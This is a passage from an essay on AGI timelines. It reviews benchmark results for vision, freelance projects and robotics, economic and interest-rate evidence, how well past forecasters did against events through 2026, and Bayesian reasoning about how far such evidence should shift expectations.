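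The critic also doubted that AI could produce the training data it would need. Patel and a student compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The main gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without knowing much about any other field.

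That result supports Patel on pre-training, but a model also has to learn to do particular jobs, and the data for that may have to come from clients and workplaces. Measuring whether an AI has improved over six months in a job could also take about six months, which would slow the research loop he describes.

### Seeing and being consistent

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

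Some of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four in a row right 89 percent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 percent of the time. A person who is right 99 percent of the time gets sixteen in a row right 85 percent of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts, so AI fails more often on the exam than on easy tasks in general. Still, a company can't leave an AI unsupervised if it makes rare, unpredictable mistakes, and checking its work uses up much of the time it saves.

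Questions about images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models longer to think helped much less with images than with text. Another test found a much larger gap between people and AI. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as which way a flag shows the wind is blowing. People scored 93.1 percent in October, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent.

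Those scores are rising quickly from one model version to the next. On the Elorian test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 30.5 percent in version 5 to 44.6 percent in version 5.5. Something similar has already happened with written puzzles. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, reported a human score of 83.7 percent from nine participants, but has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model.

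AI's weak vision affects when AGI will arrive, because designers, engineers and many office workers have to look closely at what they make. It supports a forecast of decades only if progress stalls, and the recent scores show no sign of that.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests many of these abilities together on 240 freelance projects that professionals had sold, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

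| When | Best AI | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In about a year, the number of projects AI completed rose from roughly 6 of 240 to 99. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, AI would complete 90 percent of the projects by about the end of August 2027.

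Some of the improvement came from changes to the agents' set-up rather than from better models. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety said that by July it was giving agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also had a second AI criticise each piece of work until that AI approved it or the budget ran out. Poor tools may therefore explain some of the low scores in 2025. Better tools can't explain all of the improvement, since in July Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 with much the same set-up, though with a larger budget.

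The centre also found that AI succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. It couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which doesn't seem to hold for this mixture of work. Forecasts based on time horizons could therefore be wrong for much remote work, but this finding alone doesn't show that they are too early.

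Even a score of 100 percent wouldn't mean that AI could do every remote job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need contact with other people and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) made the same point about tests of this kind. The tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is.

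Epoch AI tried to include more of that work by testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index of general ability. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI, calls the difference between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes trials in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

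One missing ability could keep AI from doing a whole job. But AI's progress on text-only tasks has been broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 such tasks. They found little evidence of sudden jumps in a few areas, and AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once. This makes it less likely that AI will become superhuman at most text work and stay useless at the rest, though the study didn't cover tasks that involve images or dealing with people.

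This evidence is a good reason to think AGI hadn't arrived by late 2026. It gives much less support to a date in the 2050s, because scores on the broadest test of paid work rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Someone who still expects AGI to take decades has to argue that AI will take much longer to master the work these tests leave out than the work they include. That could be true, but nobody has measured it well yet.

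### Physical work

Robots are much further behind, at least in cost. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), they can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They are as cheap as human workers for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Each year they have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work they still can't do. Jobs such as nursing and general repair are among the hardest for them.

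These are strong reasons to expect HLMI and the full automation of labour to come late, but they have almost no bearing on when AGI as the expert panel defines it will arrive, because that definition leaves out physical work. The trends also cover a period in which people did nearly all the engineering, so they would probably change if AI could design better robots, although somebody would still have to build the factories.

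### Shouldn't the economy be changing by now?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divided the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce AI far more capable than any person, and the resulting AI will transform the world shortly afterwards. The first two are about when somebody builds the technology, and the third is about how quickly it spreads. Sceptics often cite evidence against the third claim as if it counted equally against the first two.

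Forecasters who expect human-level AI to take decades most often point out that AI has had little visible effect on economic growth or employment. Hong and colleagues note that its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute this gap to the benchmarks, which tend to use tasks that are easy to grade and to compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

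Slow adoption is only part of the explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that close to 53 percent of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster spread than the personal computer or the internet achieved. It estimated that generative AI gives Americans $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay for it. That is about 0.6 percent of the American economy by Erdil's figures, and GDP mostly leaves such benefits out. One likely reason output has hardly changed despite such wide use is that AI still can't do most jobs from start to finish.

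The lack of a boom is therefore some evidence about AI's ability, but only its ability in the recent past. An AI that can do 90 percent of a job still needs a person for the rest, so its effect may stay small until it can do nearly everything. Businesses also need time to change. AI completed one in forty projects on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and clients can't have reorganised their work around abilities that appeared in November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study that month with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and needed more hours. So far, what freelancers do seems to be changing, but there is no sign that clients have stopped needing them.

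### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates are better evidence of what investors expect than the lack of a boom so far. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that inflation-adjusted long-term rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less, so lenders would demand a higher return in either case. Inflation-adjusted rates at the time were too low to fit either expectation, so the economists concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about thirty years.

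A standard formula describes the effect of growth:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1 percent a year and the economy normally grows 1.5 percent a year, which gives a real rate of 2.5 percent. Now suppose investors think there might be a boom, starting in three years, in which everyone's consumption grows 30 percent a year. The rate on a ten-year bond depends on how likely they think it is:

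| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 7.8% |

Ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide the effect on real interest rates if investors saw a 5 percent chance of an imminent boom, but not if they saw a 50 percent chance. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't expect one.

It is less clear whether investors are right. Markets usually correct mistakes, but here the correction could take years. Someone who expects a boom can borrow heavily and wait, but lenders limit how much, and the bet may look foolish for a long time before it pays off. Most investors also haven't studied AI forecasts closely. Trusting the bond market is another way of deferring to experts, who in this case have money at stake but rarely specialise in the subject.

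The model also assumes that savers share in the boom. If workers expect AI to take their jobs while its owners get the profits, they may save more, which would push rates down. And interest rates reflect expected growth, not the date of an invention. An investor who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2028, but expected it to raise growth only slightly for the first ten years, would have little reason to demand a higher rate.

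### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, about as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, as happened with electricity. They call this view "AI as normal technology". Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and banks that adopt AI also have to work out who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

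In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said this view was correct unless there was some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, a possibility he said people should take seriously. But he argued that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. People can accept that and still expect AGI in 2028, because his argument is mainly about what happens after somebody builds AGI.

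AI companies can also avoid many of these delays. They don't need a hospital's permission to use AI in their own research, and they can change their working methods faster than most employers. If reaching AGI depends mostly on AI research, slow institutions elsewhere may have little effect on when it arrives.

Slow adoption by businesses could still delay AGI in two ways. If AI has to learn some jobs from experience in real workplaces, employers who don't let it in will prevent it from getting that experience and improving. AI companies also depend on customers or investors to pay for their computing power, so they would run short of money sooner if most businesses were still deciding how to use the AI they already had.

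## Whose forecasts have been more accurate so far?

Since 2022, AI has reached most measurable milestones sooner than nearly every group of forecasters expected. Superforecasters and the public were usually furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has happened, but it came closer than most. People who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now have been right.

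Nobody can score the arrival dates themselves yet. A median of 2050 will stay untested for decades unless AGI comes early. AGI's absence so far favours late dates, but only slightly. Suppose that in early 2025 one forecaster gave AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1 percent. If 2026 ends without AGI, the first forecaster gave that outcome 88 percent and the second gave it 99. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour the second by about 53 to 47.

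People therefore score forecasts of nearer events, such as test results and company revenue. These scores help only if people who judge the current pace of AI well are also better at predicting when it will reach human level, which is plausible but unproven.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which checks forecasts made since early 2025 against events up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems.

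| Question | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%; experts, superforecasters and the public well below that on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
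| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most about 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economic growth and jobs | Most expected no large effect by now | No large effect |

The mathematics and programming forecasts were the worst. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, but AI reached roughly that level more than three years early. The forecasts for AI-assisted work were only about 30 percent too low.

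The groups' time-horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey. The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implied a return to the long-run rate of doubling about every seven months.

The institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even if the horizon has doubled only every seven months since May, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters' median is closer to that date than the experts', so superforecasters don't always predict slower progress than experts do.

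Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had already argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the institute wrote the panel's questions before anyone knew the answers, and Todd reports his own misses, most of which were in the same direction as everyone else's. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

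He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If a score keeps doubling at a steady pace, going from 10 to 20 percent takes about as long as going from 2 to 4. Near the top of the scale, it makes more sense to track the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. By Epoch AI's figures, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Someone who expected the odds to grow as much again the next year would have forecast 96 percent for the end of 2026. But even with the right method, the forecast depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24 percent in December 2024, and starting from there gives a forecast of only about 60 percent.

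### Does OpenAI's lower revenue change the result?

Shortly before Todd published his comparison, news reports cast doubt on one of its inputs, OpenAI's annualized revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion, down from the previously reported figure of about $70 billion. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, OpenAI told investors that its September figure was almost $50 billion.

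If the July total of $100 billion contained a similar overstatement, the true total was about $80 billion, still below the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion. But Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September at around $65 billion. With OpenAI's corrected $50 billion, the total is about $115 billion, so the two companies had passed the forecast at least three months before its deadline.

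The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through partners, as OpenAI's higher figure did. Cutting Anthropic's $65 billion by two-sevenths, the same proportion as OpenAI's, leaves about $46 billion, for a total of about $96 billion. The superforecasters' estimate was still too low, though by much less than under the original figures.

The correction counts more heavily against Todd's own forecast. His median for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he had already said it might be too optimistic. The two largest companies were at $115 billion in September, so they would have to nearly double their revenue in three months unless smaller ones made up much of the difference.

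### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a longer test than eighteen months, since some of its questions took three years to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. Four of these were about AI. Three covered scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long passages (QuALITY), and the fourth covered when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

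| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These same superforecasters gave transformative AI less than a 4 percent chance of arriving by 2070. General doubt about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts, because they and the experts were both too optimistic about green energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

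Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The organisers point out that this was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend either. For someone without special knowledge, extending the trend is a better starting point than assuming that a surprising trend will soon stop.

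### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Volunteers who already believed in early AGI made more accurate forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 of them, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
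| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, with some too high and others too low. On FrontierMath, the volunteers were almost exactly right about the end of 2025, but Todd, forecasting at least seven months later, gave a lower figure for the end of 2026. Some of the revenue error arose because the survey supplied an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

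Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third among the 421. Her next forecasts proved too slow within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a few in case progress had sped up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, which requires a doubling about every three months.

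Her other forecasts for 2026 have been more accurate. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of managing each of five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored these forecasts as of 13 August, with help from two AI models. AI had clearly or probably managed three of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, making a basic visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. It had arguably managed one of the harder ones, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, although people doubted that AI could write the paper unaided.

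Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four easier tasks and one harder task by December. By mid-August it had managed three easier tasks and one harder one, which is only a little ahead of schedule. Progress was also very uneven. AI was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't confirm that one had organised a child's birthday party.

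### Mathematics: a 29-year forecast that lasted two years

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers' median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute's list has seven famous problems, with a million-dollar prize for each.

Other groups expected AI to solve a Millennium Problem sooner, though they answered different questions. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. That question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Murphy and colleagues reported that LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, such a problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by December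 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

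Whether each forecast has come true depends on how much of the work it required AI to do. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That easily counts as substantial assistance, so the event LEAP's experts were asked about happened about fourteen years before the date they forecast. The proof doesn't meet the Metaculus conditions, because Claude didn't work independently. The 2024 survey asked researchers about AI solving the problem, and the September result fits that better because Todd credits it to AI.

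The median was off by 28 years, but a fairer test of the forecast is how unlikely it made the event. If the chance of success is the same every year and the median is 29 years away, the chance of success in the first two years is just under 5 percent. By the same reasoning, a 60 percent chance over fifteen years gives about 6 percent in the first year. The experts were badly surprised, but an event with a 5 percent chance does happen now and then. Bad luck is still a poor explanation, because AI also beat their forecasts on FrontierMath, on programming and at the Olympiad.

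Todd's explanation of his own 7 percent is more useful, because many people give the same reason for expecting AGI to take decades. He had thought that answering hard questions with known answers might be much easier for AI than having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. People who expect AGI to take decades can still argue that the gap is larger in subjects where computers can't check whether a new idea works.

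Some people also expected too much too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list compiled by the blogger jessicata, includes a prediction from Aidan McLau, who thought it 60 percent likely that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong about the year, but only by about nine months. According to Todd, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the few who predicted the 2026 results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

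### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions so that its story could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how far each measure had moved with how far it was predicted to move. A pace of 50 percent means that a change predicted to take six months took a year.

The forecasting group's overall estimate, that progress has run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in AI 2027, combines very different results. AI 2027 had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late, while its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The 80 percent time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the pace in the forecast the group had meant to publish, but only 66 percent of the pace in the graph it shared,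 which contained an error. The overall estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave 58 to 66 percent, while the median of the individual predictions was 84 percent.

By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the world's pace to 70 to 90 percent of the story's. Some of that rise may come from a change in what they counted, because they had dropped the oldest predictions, including predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores that had proved too high. At that pace, the world was roughly two to five months behind the story sixteen months after publication. In November, based on METR's findings, they estimated that the world had moved ahead of the story on one measure, the amount by which AI was speeding up AI research.

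The story's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. The leading American company is also secure by then against organised cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, but the group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard. The least accurate numerical prediction was the share of Americans who would name AI or technology as a major national problem.

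The group graded its own forecasts, so its exact percentages deserve some caution, but even the lowest implies a much smaller error than the survey's error on mathematics. On the same scale, AI solved a Millennium problem at more than fifteen times the pace the median researcher expected. That is the most extreme example available, but on AI-assisted work the ordinary forecasts were about as accurate as *AI 2027*.

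### Company leaders and their dates

Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. That hadn't happened across the industry by the end of the year, although by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. His dates for AGI have also moved later. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that in about mid-2023 Amodei had expected something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and that twenty months later he was still saying two to three years. The first of those periods has now passed. The same commenter pointed to Elon Musk's long record of missed dates for self-driving cars.

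Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* also quotes an official forecast from Anthropic, which told the American government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI may already be close to that in mathematics, but the definition also covers biology, engineering and most other fields. Todd's rule would give Anthropic three times the roughly 22 months it predicted, or until the autumn of 2030, but nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long.

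Outsiders may dispute a company's claim to have met a target. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch (2026) put the probability that this met its own definition at 43 percent, because that definition requires the system to be autonomous. People who run AI companies choose the targets, control most of the evidence and gain from good news. Their dates have been more accurate than critics usually admit, but outsiders should still expect milestones to arrive later than those dates.

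Sceptics have also made some accurate forecasts. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and he was right.

### Can a good short-term record predict AGI?

The slow forecasts have made fewer separate errors than it appears, because AI's scores on different tests tend to rise together. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four outcomes happened because language models improved faster than expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between the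 two, probably nearer 3 to 1.

Most of the questions are also about tasks that are easy to specify and check, which are the tasks AI has improved at fastest. Cotra admits she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to describe. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) compares using benchmarks to searching under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. It extends the comparison even to GDPval, a test of realistic work tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of professionals. The cautious forecasts have done best on questions far from any benchmark, such as economic growth, jobs and whether the public is worried. Revenue is an important exception, since customers aren't paying for test scores and their spending surprised even the volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030.

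Two people can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI. Ege Erdil, for example, doubts that benchmarks measure the distance to AGI very well, so high scores don't refute him. Epoch AI's volunteers predicted 2025 about equally well whether they expected HLMI early or late. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. That risk is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, but in both cases short-term accuracy was about the same on each side of the long-term dispute.

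The direction of the errors could also change. In 2023, Asterisk checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and concluded that the researchers had got the pace about right. Within three years, forecasts about mathematics from the same series of surveys had proved far too slow. Anyone relying on the researchers' good record would have missed that change, and assuming that they are always too slow could lead to a similar mistake.

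Most people on both sides are also overconfident. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow that, on a typical question, at most half of them could be right.

Some forecasts of AGI itself can soon be checked. Anthropic's is for early 2027. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave a 9 percent chance.

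## How far should the evidence move someone who began with the default view?

In a simple example with invented numbers, strong evidence of fast progress raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2032 to about two and a half times its earlier value, but leaves it below 50%. How far someone should move depends on their starting estimate and on how closely they think measured progress tracks progress toward AGI.

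### A worked example

Suppose someone is weighing two models of AI progress. In the fast model, AI keeps improving at about its recent pace, and AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032. In the slow model, obstacles soon slow progress, and the chance is 5 percent. If they think the fast model is 20 percent likely to be right and the slow one 80 percent, their overall probability of AGI by 2032 is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14 percent.

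Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the fast model is right ÷ its chance if the slow model is right)

Suppose the results of the last few years were eight times more likely under the fast model than under the other. The person's odds on the fast model were 1 to 4, so they become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of about 67 percent. The person's chance of AGI by 2032 is then about 0.67 × 50 + 0.33 × 5, or 35 percent.

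A factor of eight isn't extravagant. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament favoured the experts over the superforecasters by somewhere between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. The same factor has very different effects on people who start in different places:

| Fast model, before | Fast model, after | AGI by 2032, before | AGI by 2032, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 30% | 7% | 18% |
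| 20% | 67% | 14% | 35% |
| 50% | 89% | 28% | 45% |

The people who start at 5 and 20 percent agree on what happened and how strong the evidence is, yet the gap between their forecasts grows from 7 percentage points to 17. A second batch of equally strong evidence would move their forecasts to 40 and 47 percent, narrowing the gap to 7 points again. So people who still disagree after seeing the same events aren't necessarily ignoring any evidence.

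The evidence barely moves someone who starts by giving early arrival a 1 percent chance. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote in September that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that many key innovations are still missing. He dismissed the idea that AI will build better versions of itself as one that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. Someone who is nearly certain he is right can reasonably expect a long wait even after seeing a great deal of evidence. But the idea's age is a poor reason for that certainty, because until recently no AI could do enough research to test it.

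### Overlapping evidence and weak evidence

The factor is easy to overstate when results are related. Suppose the factor of eight came from three results, each twice as likely under the fast model. Multiplying 2 × 2 × 2 is correct only if each result would still surprise someone who believed the slow model and had already seen the other two. If a single improvement in training caused all three, they count once, and the factor is 2. If they are partly related, the second result might add a factor of 1.5 and the third 1.2, for a total of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6.

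Evidence can also be strong but bear mostly on something other than when AGI will arrive. Someone might accept that the fast model is right about test scores but doubt that high scores lead to AGI. They might then give AGI only a 15 percent chance by 2032, even assuming the fast model is correct.

| Starting from 20% on the fast model | Fast model, after | AGI by 2032, before | AGI by 2032, after |
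|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate results | 67% | 14% | 35% |
| Three results that partly overlap | 47% | 14% | 26% |
| One surprise that appears three times | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| Three separate results, but scores say little about AGI | 67% | 7% | 12% |

The last row describes doubts about benchmarks like the ones Erdil holds, which Epoch AI calls a crucial difference between him and Lifland. More high benchmark scores won't settle those doubts, but results from long, messy work that computers can't grade would do more to resolve them.

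### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argued in his essay for Forethought that most people shouldn't choose between "short" and "long" timelines, and should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His first reason is that very well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are almost certainly wrong, but when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time.

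Ord's second reason is that the experts' own ranges are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a curve for when AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. The curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a lot. Ord thought averaging the three was a reasonable approach.

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave AI that matches top experts a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. On those odds, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one.

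Ord argues that people who hold the default view shouldn't use uncertainty as a reason to believe whichever date suits them. He compares anyone who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He adds that they shouldn't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the technology arrives, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

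People who expect AGI soon should prepare for that without betting everything on it. Writing a book could still be worthwhile, for example, even though a book takes about five years to have much effect, because Ord gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He also warned them against naming a single year. If they name 2027 and AGI doesn't arrive by then, many people will dismiss the concern along with the date.

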